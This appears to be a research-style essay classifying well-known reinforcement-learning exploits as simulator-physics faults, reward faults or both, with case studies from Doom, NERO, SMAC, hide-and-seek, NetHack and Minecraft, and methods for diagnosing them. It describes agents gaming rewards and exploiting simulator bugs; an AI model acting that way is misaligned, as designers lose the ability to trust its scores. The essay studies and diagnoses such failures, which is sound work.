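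The creature gained energy because it had done no work to get into the floor. When a rubber ball hits the ground, its kinetic energy goes into compressing the rubber, and the rebound returns at most that amount. In the simulator, a cell could be above the floor at one step and well below it at the next without pushing against anything. If the correcting force acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, as it does in many engines, a cell at depth $d$ can gain up to $\tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$ as it is pushed out. A cell falling at one metre per second can sink 1 mm in a step of 0.001 seconds, or 10 mm in a step of 0.01 seconds. Because the energy grows with the square of the depth, the longer step can yield a hundred times as much.

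The size of this error depended on the creature's body, and the search moved to bodies for which the floor failed. Someone who had checked the simulator on large, typical bodies would have seen fine time steps and little penetration, and might reasonably have concluded that the floor worked.

The researchers increased damping at ground contact, adjusted the time-step calculation and raised the minimum size of a creature. They did not change the distance measure. The size limit ruled out the bodies for which the physics was worst, without correcting the physics or the reward.

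Vibration alone would have been a poor way to diagnose the bug, because Cheney and colleagues' published gaits include "Jitter", in which the robot moves by bouncing its back section up and down. To tell whether a bouncing robot is exploiting the simulator, we need to know where the energy for the bounce comes from.

In the video game NERO, players train robot fighters by evolution and place walls for them to learn to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, and report that the robots walked around the walls once the developers had dealt with it. Repairing the physics would also stop a mixed exploit, so this result alone doesn't rule one out. But the reward had no obvious fault, since the robots were meant to get to the other side, and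 they could do so by climbing only because of the bug.

### Forces too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the plane quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected this to take many generations. When he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he began to suspect the simulator.

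The controllers produced forces too large for the program to store. A computer that stores a whole number in 16 binary digits, for example, can count up to 65,535, and the next number comes out as 0. In the same way, Feldt's simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, and the controller got a perfect score for low force.

This is a dynamics exploit if the force is part of the simulated physics and the score is only calculated from it. However, a force of zero would not stop an aircraft, so the simulator may have slowed the plane using the correct force and passed the overflowed number only to the score. In that case, the fault was in how the program computed the reward. Lehman and colleagues place the error in the force calculation when the hook catches the cable, which doesn't settle the question.

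### Monsters that stop firing

Programmers wrote all of these simulators by hand, so once somebody noticed the behaviour, they could look for the faulty line of code. A learned simulator, or world model, has no such line, and its errors depend on the data it learned from. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a world model and then tested it in the real game.

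The game was a scenario from the shooter Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The scenario has no explicit reward, so Ha and Schmidhuber used the number of time steps the agent survived, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. Their system had three parts:

- A compressor turned each video frame into 64 numbers.
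- A recurrent neural network predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. It learned from 10,000 games played at random.
- A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm tuned it to survive for as long as possible inside the network's predictions.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some of the imagined games. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving, which is impossible in the real game.

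Ha and Schmidhuber offer two explanations. The network was trained only on random play, so a controller that played differently could reach situations where the network had little data and its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find moves that manipulated the predictions directly.

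The designers wanted the agent to survive and rewarded survival, so the reward needed no correction. The score was wrong because the network that simulated the game also determined whether the agent had died, and it simulated too few fireballs.

The network's design let Ha and Schmidhuber vary the dynamics. It predicted a mixture of possibilities for the next frame, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the program drew one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the program almost always draws the most likely possibility, and at a high one it draws unlikely possibilities more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

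| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | not reported | 210 ± 108 |

Each of the first five rows is close to a controlled test for a dynamics exploit, because the controller and the reward of one point per step survived stay the same and only the dynamics change. At the two lowest temperatures, the score falls by more than 90 percent when the controller moves from the model to the real game.

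What the controllers at low temperatures had learned is less clear. At 0.10, the monsters never fire whatever the agent does, because the network gets stuck on the possibility in which they hold still. Almost any controller then survives to the end, so evolution has no basis for selecting among them. In the real game this controller scored 193, against 210 for random moves, which is practically the same given how much scores vary between games. It therefore seems more likely to have learned nothing than to have learned a trick.

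*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model "trivial" if every policy has the same value in it. A trivial model cannot be exploitable in the paper's sense because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The model at 0.10 is nearly trivial. Its scores are very inaccurate, but they mostly fail to guide the search rather than mislead it.

In the row for temperature 0.50, the scores are almost the same as at 0.10, but the monsters might have failed to shoot whatever the agent did, or only when a controller had learned how to stop them. Running an agent that moves at random inside the model at each temperature would have separated these possibilities. If that agent also survived for about 2,000 steps, the fault would be in the model alone. If it died early, the controller must have found a way to keep the monsters from shooting.

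The differences down the right-hand column may not be the effect of better physics, because raising the temperature doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate. At high temperatures the fireballs may move more erratically than in the real game, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The most successful controller came from a model that was harder than the game, scoring 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the trick and some from practising under harder conditions. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, describes the temperature as controlling a trade-off between realism and exploitability.

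The differences among the higher temperatures are also less certain than the collapse at the lower ones. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over 100 games, the rise from 868 to 1,092 is about three standard errors. But the table has only one result per temperature, so we can't tell how much the score would change if Ha and Schmidhuber trained another controller at the same setting.

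### Overestimates without a bug

The Doom model was badly wrong about fireballs. An optimizer can also profit from errors that average out to zero.

Suppose a robot has two gaits, and each would score 5 on the real floor. The designers have to estimate the floor's friction, and their estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. Gait A works better on floors with good grip, so the simulator gives it 6 when the estimate is too high and 4 when it is too low. Gait B works better on slippery floors and gets the opposite scores. Each gait's simulated score is right on average, but training keeps whichever gait scores higher in the simulator, and that gait always scores 6. The real robot therefore always scores 1 point less than the simulator predicted.

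Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a policy and $\xi$ for physical quantities such as mass and friction. Let $J(\theta)$ be the policy's true value, averaged over the conditions the robot might meet. The designers can't compute this, so they draw $n$ sets of conditions and average the policy's value over those:

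$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

The bias is the average score of the policy that looks best, minus the value of the policy that really is best:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

The bias can't be negative. In each draw of the conditions, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any one policy chosen beforehand. Averaged over all the draws, the highest estimate is therefore at least that policy's true value. This holds for every policy, including the best one. The bias can be zero if the same policy has the highest estimate in every draw, although Muratore and colleagues describe it as always positive. It appears when the errors affect which policy has the highest estimate.

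In the example, the bias is 1 with a single estimate of friction. It falls to 0.5 if the designers average the scores over two independent estimates, and to 0.375 if they average over four. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding more conditions never increases the expected bias.

The two gaits are equally good, so the designers lose nothing by picking either, even though they overestimate the one they pick. Suppose instead that gait B is really worth 4.5, and the simulator scores it 5.5 or 3.5. When the friction estimate is too low, training picks B, the worse gait, because it scores 5.5 and A scores 4. The winner is overrated by 1 point in both cases. On average, 0.75 of that point is the bias and 0.25 is the value lost by sometimes choosing the worse gait. Muratore and colleagues track this loss separately and call it the "optimality gap", meaning how much worse the chosen policy is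 than the best available.

The proof requires each policy's estimated *value* to be right on average. Having the right friction on average isn't enough, because value isn't linear in the dynamics, as the example of the robot that might fall over showed. Friction errors that average to zero can still leave a gait overrated or underrated. Muratore and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the target as an average over many possible conditions. For a particular robot on a particular floor, the nonlinearity could add to the bias or offset it.

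A simulator can therefore have no systematic fault and still produce disappointing policies. Debugging won't help much, because there may be no impossible movement or faulty line of code to find. The same effect can distort an evaluation. Ha and Schmidhuber's figure of 1,092 is the best of five real-game averages, so using those averages to choose the temperature probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new games.

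### Measurements in current world models

Researchers in 2026 still treated exploitation as a normal problem. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, write that agents typically exploit the inaccuracies of a learned model, and they measure this by how far the predicted return exceeds the real one. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls simulator exploitation the central risk of training in a learned environment and recommends checking, among other things, whether the model preserves the ranking of policies. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. One that overrates every policy by exactly 10 points preserves the ranking, while one with a much smaller average error can put the two best policies in the wrong order.

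*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes an agent for a multiplayer battle game with ten heroes. The policy was trained only in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, and it won 70.2 percent of its real games on one of the two sides. Unlike the collapse in Doom, this result shows that long training inside a model can transfer to the real game.

The policy exploited the model in this system too. It was learning to stop fighting, so its kills, deaths and wins in the real game all fell. No measurement taken inside the model tracked the decline, so the researchers could detect it only by playing the real game. They also repeatedly retrained the model on the policy's newest real games, so the 70.2 percent win rate doesn't tell us how the agent would have done with a fixed model.

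Their measurements of individual game mechanics suggest a cause. The model reproduced towers, lanes and total damage, but it generated only 17 percent of the real stuns, and heroes died 2.4 times less often than in the real game. If fights in the model seldom kill anyone, an agent has less reason to learn to fight well. This explanation is plausible but not established. One test would be to correct only the death rate and see whether the policy starts fighting again.

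*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Its planner takes a few candidate plans from a trained policy, improves each using the world model's predictions, carries out the first action of the best plan and then replans. To look for exploitation, Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were quite small over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and they conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

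They suggest that the planner looks only a short way ahead and that replanning at every step corrects errors before they build up. The planner also does less searching. The version built on Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined episodes, evaluates the model 75 times per step, compared with 120,000 for an older planner called PlaNet, so it has less chance of finding a plan that scores well because of an error. However, the policy that supplied the plans had itself trained on the model's predictions and could have found errors then.

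The result covers one task, and Spieler and Behnke note that their models of other environments may be less accurate. In a separate test on three tasks, they found that planning further ahead or optimizing for longer could worsen performance in some environments. They suspect an inaccurate model is responsible, particularly when the planning horizon is longer than the one used in training. This would fit the theory, in which small errors in the dynamics do more damage over longer horizons, but the test doesn't rule out other problems with the optimization.

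It is also hard to separate wrong physics from wrong reward in these comparisons. Dreamer learns to predict both the reward and the next state, so a gap between predicted and actual returns could come from either prediction, and a small gap could mean that two errors cancel. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports both faults in robots that plan by predicting video of what their actions will do. The planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model and in the reward function, and the robots' performance became inconsistent. The Doom experiment is easier to interpret because its reward was a count of the steps survived. The network predicted whether the agent died, but it did not learn how many points survival was worth.

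## Which well-known cases come from the reward, and which need both faults?

NERO's wall-climbing robots and the agent trained inside the Doom model had a sound reward but a faulty simulated world. In CoastRunners, the fault was in the reward. OpenAI trained the boat on the game's own points, assuming that they would reflect progress in the race. While circling in its lagoon, the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it still outscored human players. More accurate physics would not have helped, because the game would still have awarded points for every target the boat hit.

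Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as how far along the course the boat is, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ steps the terms in the middle cancel, and the discounted total is

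$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a boat that returns to its starting point has a total reward of zero. CoastRunners instead rewards hitting targets, which reappear, so each lap of the lagoon adds as much reward as the last.

### Does the track share the blame?

Dharna and colleagues argue that the boat would likely not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. They conclude that designers have to consider the whole environment, not just the reward function.

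They are right about this, but it doesn't make CoastRunners a dynamics exploit. The game's makers built the lagoon and the reappearing targets into it. Repairing NERO's walls brought the simulator closer to the world its developers wanted, but removing the lagoon would only replace one correct world with another where the same flawed scoring happens to do less harm.

Every reward exploit depends on the dynamics in this weaker sense. A score that works on one track can fail on another, so it is worth testing on several.

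Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and, to make it explore, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent stopped in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues list three things that made this possible: a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that observed raw pixels. Changing any of them could have ended the behaviour, but the flowers in Pokémon are supposed to move, and only the reward departed from what Whidden wanted.

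### A flipped brick and a regrowing shield

Krakovna and colleagues' other main example of a faulty reward is a Lego task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. The coded reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face when the robot wasn't touching the brick. The robot turned the red brick upside down and left it there.

Stacking lifts the red brick's bottom face by the height of the blue brick, and flipping lifts it by the height of the red brick itself. If the two bricks are equally tall, both outcomes earn about the same reward, and flipping is much easier. A real brick would give the same measurement, so there is no physics to correct. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, which rules out flipping, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick, which rules out resting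 the red brick on something else.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has a similar fault in a more complicated score. It is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of SMAC, the agents share a reward at each step for the health and shield points that enemies lose. SMAC scales this reward so that the total should be between 0 and 20.

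Some enemies, from a race called the Protoss, can regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these enemies and instead kept letting the shields recover and damaging them again.

Let $D_0$ be the enemy's health and shield points at the start, $D_T$ the points left at the end, and $G$ the points regrown in between. The total damage is then

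$$D_0 - D_T + G$$

Ignoring bonuses, agents earn the full 20 if they immediately kill a hypothetical enemy with 100 health and 100 shield points. They can earn another 10 each time they wear down the whole shield and let it regrow, so killing the enemy after three such cycles brings the total to 50. *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can push the total above 20.

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the regrowth among the features of the simulation and explains that it begins after a unit has spent some time out of combat. SMAC runs on StarCraft II itself, so the simulated and target dynamics both include the regrowth. If the reward also subtracted regrown points, $G$ would drop out of the total and the agents would gain nothing by waiting. The exploit therefore needs only the faulty reward.

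### Three exploits in one game of hide-and-seek

A team led by Bowen Baker at OpenAI trained two groups of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had a head start, during which the seekers couldn't move and neither group received a reward. The agents' tricks had different causes and met with different responses, although Dharna and colleagues present them as a single anecdote.

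In the first trick, hiders picked up a piece of the scenery and ran away behind it endlessly, which they could do because the floor in early versions had no edge. Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders used a wall and would always win, while the technology site Packt Hub reports that they ran off with a box, and only in rare cases. The researchers made both kinds of repair, putting walls around the play area and adding a penalty for going too far outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got through the walls.

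The simulator computed the run correctly, and the hiders really were hidden, but no rule limited where players could go. If the researchers always had a bounded playground in mind, as people who play hide-and-seek usually do, the missing boundary is a difference between the simulated and the target dynamics, and endless running is a dynamics exploit caused by an omission. The penalty enforces the boundary through the score, but it doesn't show that the score for hiding was wrong.

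The second trick was box surfing, which appeared after 380 million matches by VentureBeat's count. A seeker used a ramp to climb onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This is impossible in the real world for the same reason you can't move a cart by standing in it and pulling on its front. Your hands pull the cart forward, your feet push it back, and the two forces cancel unless something outside pushes. In the simulator, an agent moved by applying a force directly to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground. No opposite force cancelled this one, so the agent and the box moved together.

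The researchers left surfing in the game. The paper on the experiment, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), describes it as one of the strategies that emerged from competition, and VentureBeat reports that the hiders responded by locking the boxes in place before the seekers could move. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to happen, but that "it was exciting when it did."

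Whether surfing counts as an exploit depends on the target. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted strategies a human might try, without flaws in the physics. Given that aim, surfing is a clear dynamics exploit, because the seekers were rewarded correctly for finding hiders and only the physics was wrong. But if the aim was to see how far competition could drive agents in whatever world they had, the simulated world was the target and surfing was a legitimate strategy.

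In the third trick, hiders pushed the ramps that seekers needed into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall and out of reach. This is a dynamics exploit, like that of the soft robots that sank into the floor, since it relies on how the simulator handles contact between solid objects. Packt Hub describes seekers exploiting contact too, by running at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them into the air. Neither Packt Hub nor Dharna and colleagues mention a repair for the ramp tricks.

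Adding walls around the play area stopped the running and so fixed one difference from the target world, but it also created another, because the hiders could push ramps through the walls.

### Winning by leaving the battlefield

SMAC's agents also found a way to win without fighting. Jakob Foerster, another of its creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping, in which the reward was presumably for winning the battle. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and StarCraft II's built-in AI, a fairly good player, then took over.

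The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues would have moved this case to the reward category if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

Imagining each correction separately gives a more consistent answer. If only the boundary is corrected, units that leave the area no longer gain an expert commander, and running away no longer wins battles. This rules out a reward exploit, however much the researchers value a victory.

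The effect of correcting only the reward is less obvious. If the intended reward is for defeating the enemy, the built-in AI's victories should be rewarded, and the case is a dynamics exploit. If it is for doing so through the agents' own play, those victories should not be rewarded, and the exploit needs both differences. The first reading seems more natural if the designers left the manner of winning to the simulator, as with the sliding robot. Foerster's complaint that the researchers wanted to train agents to control the units gives the second reading some support.

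### Scores taken from appearances

In the next two cases, which seem almost identical, a program used what the game displayed to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Only one of them needs a fault in the game.

In the 1987 dungeon game NetHack, one standard task for AI agents is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on this task using a second reward derived from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, while earlier methods had often failed completely.

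The agent did this without leaving the first level. Dharna and colleagues recount that it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random at each step. Eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function recorded a success.

Waiting pays off quickly. Suppose that there are 400 possible appearances, all equally likely, and that one monster stays next to the agent for 300 steps. The chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once is

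$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{300} \approx 0.53$$

NetHack's programmers added hallucination on purpose, and it worked as designed. The fault was in the reward function, which checked the monster's appearance instead of its identity. This makes the case a reward exploit, like the regrowing shields.

The other case comes from Minecraft. OpenAI researchers trained a model to imitate human players from online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as making tools. A player who clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment can make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The player spends no materials and can't use the item, and the game doesn't register a crafting event, but the reward function counted the item as obtained.

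Unlike hallucination, the phantom item is a glitch. The makers of Minecraft almost certainly didn't intend players to hold a crafting table that they can't put down. If we correct only the glitch, no phantom item appears for the reward function to count. If we correct only the reward function, so that it rewards real crafting, the phantom appears but earns no reward. The agent needed both faults, so this is a mixed exploit, and all of its unearned reward belongs to the interaction term. Someone who wanted an agent for Minecraft exactly as released, glitches included, would treat the phantom as part of the target world and attribute the exploit entirely to the reward.

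The trick also kept the agent from reaching later, higher-reward items, because it needed a wooden pickaxe to get them and couldn't make one without a working crafting table. The researchers think this is the main reason the model failed to learn even the first steps towards a pickaxe.

The researchers didn't see the problem when they started from a different model, one specialised in the first few minutes of human play. That model was already good at making crafting tables and simple tools, so it could reach rewards that a phantom table would have kept it from getting. The reward and the game still had the same faults, but the exploit was no longer the best strategy the agent could find.

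### Where did the aircraft's force disappear?

Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the overflow in Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator corrupted the simulated motion or only the number used to calculate the score.

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes the scoring in enough detail to narrow this down. The simulator computes the aircraft's position, speed, deceleration and forces every 62.5 milliseconds, and the evolved program sets the brake pressure once for every 10 metres of cable. A perfect score is zero, and the program collects penalties for four failures:

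- the aircraft runs past 335 metres
- the force on the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons
- the pilot undergoes more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity (2.8 g)
- the force on the hook exceeds what the aircraft's structure can bear

Running past 335 metres carries a large penalty, so a nearly perfect program must have stopped the aircraft inside the simulation. If the overflow had removed the force from the motion as well as from the score, it would have helped the program no more than releasing the brake. The program would still have had to stop the aircraft at other moments, with forces that the score recorded correctly. The overflow is therefore useful only if the aircraft slows down while the recorded force is zero.

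It would then be very useful. An aircraft that lands at 80 metres per second and stops within 10 metres decelerates at

$$\frac{80^2}{2 \times 10} = 320 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

or about 33 g. In half of Feldt's published settings, the score had no penalty for stopping too early, so even this landing would have been perfect if the forces read as zero.

The later results show how much the overflow helped the first controllers. Even the best of the 80 programs in the 1998 paper failed 392 of 10,000 test landings. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), some programs protected the pilot better but were worse at stopping the aircraft in time, and others did the reverse. A program whose braking force doesn't register avoids this trade-off, which would explain why the first controllers did so well so early.

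So the overflow probably affected only the measurement, not the motion. If so, the motion has no error to correct, and correcting the measurement would expose the huge forces. That makes the case a reward exploit, even though the bug was in the simulator's code. This is an inference from the published design, and it assumes that Feldt scored the original 1997 landings similarly. Still, the case shows that finding a bug in a simulator isn't enough to establish that the physics was wrong. Feldt called the evaluation environment, which includes the simulator and the scoring, a "single point of failure".

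### A circuit without a simulator

Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits on a physical board of programmable switches and transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which an oscillator normally needs to keep time. The fitness function rewarded circuits for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and holding it steady.

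One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

Bird and Layzell's experiment used no simulator, so no simulated physics could be wrong. They blamed the fitness function, which they wrote "rewarded amplifiers, even if the output signal was noise". The function also sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at the intended frequency, and some of the radio signals were stable for that long.

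The dynamics could still differ from those of the target world, because the circuits evolved in one particular room. If Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator that would work anywhere, the target world included rooms without computers, where the receiver would have had nothing to receive. Correcting either the room or the score would then have removed the circuit's high fitness, so the exploit would be mixed. If they only wanted an oscillator for that room, it is a reward exploit. It can't be a pure dynamics exploit, because the signal was unsteady even in the laboratory where the circuit evolved. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless classify it as an environmental weakness.

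### Sorting by repair and sorting by cause

Sorting failures by cause gives the same trick the same label no matter how an engineer fixes it. If the repair decided the label, two engineers who found the same StarCraft trick in the same simulator would report different kinds of failure when one moved the boundary and the other added a penalty.

A single fix can also be described in two ways. Besides the twitching swimmers, Karl Sims evolved creatures to move over land and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Many grew tall and stiff and then fell over, and some added a somersault to keep going. Lehman and colleagues report that the solution was to let each creature settle before scoring began. This could be a change to the reward, which now ignores the initial fall, or to the starting state, since each creature now begins its scored time on the ground. Either way,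 the creatures were exploiting the reward, because tall objects really do fall over and Sims rewarded speed when he wanted locomotion.

| Case | What the researchers changed | Label from the repair | Label from the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching flowers | How new a screen must be to earn reward | Reward | Reward exploit |
| Falling creatures | Time to settle before scoring | Reward or starting state | Reward exploit |
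| Endless running | Walls and a penalty | Both | Dynamics exploit, if the intended playground had an edge |
| Handing units to the built-in AI | Boundary logic | Environment | Dynamics exploit, or mixed if only the agents' own victories count |
| Phantom items | The model that training started from | Neither | Mixed exploit |

One advantage of sorting cases by repair is that researchers usually record what they changed but seldom write down everything they wanted. For a reader with only a short anecdote, the repair may be the best evidence available. But an engineer who has just discovered an exploit needs a diagnosis to choose a repair, and can't get one from a label that depends on the repair.

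## How often are famous cases blamed on the wrong fault?

Before choosing a repair, an engineer can diagnose an exploit by replaying it with one thing changed. This requires a recording of the agent's actions and the resulting motion. The first replay should change nothing, because if its motion differs from the recording, later differences could come from the replay itself rather than from the change.

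*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SimuGuard, a tool that exactly replays episodes from simulated robots by rebuilding the scene and starting from the first step. The researchers chose this method because they found that the physics engine PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching, and that episodes restarted from such a state drifted by millimetres to centimetres.

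### Replaying with different physics

The easiest change to try is a shorter time step. The simulated weight on a spring ended one second with 51 times its starting energy. Halving the step would reduce that to about 7 times, and halving it again would reduce it to 2.7 times. If an exploit's score drops in the same way, the simulator's treatment of time is probably producing it. Each action has to last the same number of seconds as before, or the replay will change the behaviour as well as the physics.

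Shortening the time step doesn't reduce every physics error, and it can make some worse. The seekers that surfed on boxes could move themselves without pushing against anything, and a shorter step would not have changed that rule. Zhou and colleagues studied robots that put a can into a thin-walled basket, after which the simulator threw it out. The physics engine, PhysX, wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket, typically 21.5 mm, and removed it within one step of 4 milliseconds. That takes a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, and removing the same overlap in 2 milliseconds would take twice that speed. Giving the engine more iterations to solve for the contact forces normally improves accuracy, but in one test it raised the can's exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second.

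A shorter step can also make ordinary behaviour look like an exploit. Small differences grow quickly when bodies collide, so an ordinary walker may fall over if it repeats its recorded actions under slightly different physics. The engineer therefore needs to replay some ordinary behaviour too, for comparison. Letting the policy react to the new physics avoids part of the problem, but then the actions change as well. When Zhou and colleagues limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects and let a policy choose its actions again, its success rate on one basket task dropped from 87.5 to 50 percent. The policy hadn't been exploiting the unlimited version, but the limit may have interfered with some contact that the task needs.

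A second simulator can catch errors that are specific to the first. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an example with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers rebuilt a learned simulator of the robot several times and trained walking policies in the rebuilt versions. In the versions that used a single network, at most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When the researchers ran the same policies in a physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

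The learned simulators had predicted unseen recordings accurately, but the 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls. Even when the researchers supplied the true history, the simulators predicted at most 12 percent of the real falls that came within the next 0.2 seconds. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. A fall means the same thing in both simulators, so a badly chosen measure can't explain the difference.

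This comparison is convincing partly because the robot stayed the same. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on rewards for humanoid movement, warns that some of its tests changed both the engine and the robot's body, so they can't isolate the effect of either. *Around the World* (2026) has a milder version of this problem. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong replayed a 270-gram walking robot's trained movements in two more simulators before trying the real robot. Isaac Lab kept the 2-millisecond step and position-controlled joints used in training, while MuJoCo used a 1-millisecond step and drove the joints by force. If the results had differed only in MuJoCo, the cause could have been the engine, the step or the joints.

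An engine's settings can matter a great deal too. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 positions with no robot present. In PhysX, the can flew out in 91 percent of them. In MuJoCo, it flew out in 5 percent with the default settings, but in 42 percent when they set MuJoCo to resolve contacts faster. Agreement between engines isn't conclusive either, because a designer can build the same mistaken assumption into both.

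If the designers want behaviour that works on a physical robot, that robot's real physics is the standard to test against. Success on the robot is usually easier to interpret than failure. A real robot that flips a real Lego brick would still earn the faulty stacking reward, which rules out simulated physics as the cause. If the robot fails, the behaviour may have exploited an error in the simulated physics, or the robot may have a mechanical fault such as a loose belt.

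### Rescoring the same motion

To test the reward, the engineer keeps the recording and changes only the score. For the Lego robot, this means checking whether the red brick is on top of the blue one. This test is worth doing even when the main concern is the physics. In the ANYmal project, one policy would have scored perfectly on a count of falls because it never fell, but it was standing still and its speed was off by 0.80 metres per second.

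If the score collapses under a better measure, the original reward was at least part of the cause. However, the new measure may really be a check on the physics. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers would score nothing under a rule that gave no reward for impossible speeds, but that wouldn't show that he was wrong to reward speed. The measure should express what the designers want from the behaviour, not list known simulator errors.

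The engineer needs both replays, because a mixed exploit fails in each of them. The engineer also has to run a replay with the physics and the reward both corrected, to catch an exploit that either fault can support on its own.

### Energy, contact forces and scripts

A check on energy can locate a physics error without a second simulator. Add up a body's kinetic energy, gravitational energy and any energy stored in springs. Over any interval, the change should satisfy

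$$\Delta E \le W_{\text{motors}} + W_{\text{outside}}$$

where the terms on the right are the work done by the body's own motors and by everything outside it. The two sides differ by whatever friction removes. If a creature gains more energy than this when its body parts collide, the collision code is the obvious suspect.

SimuGuard uses a rougher check based on speed. An object that falls a height $\Delta z$ reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$. In one case, a can left its basket at 22 metres per second, a speed it would have reached only after falling about 25 metres. The tool flags an object that starts moving on contact and goes more than 1.5 times as fast as it would from free fall, unless the robot passed on the motion through another object. Speed is only a stand-in for work, so Zhou and colleagues had people review the flagged clips.

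Box surfing would pass the energy check, because the work done by the agent's own force would count as work by its motors. It would fail a momentum check, because the agent and the box speed up with nothing outside pushing them. Neither check works on a learned model that outputs only pictures, since it has no forces to add up. Most simulators gain or lose a little energy somewhere, so the engineer also has to show that the error earned the score.

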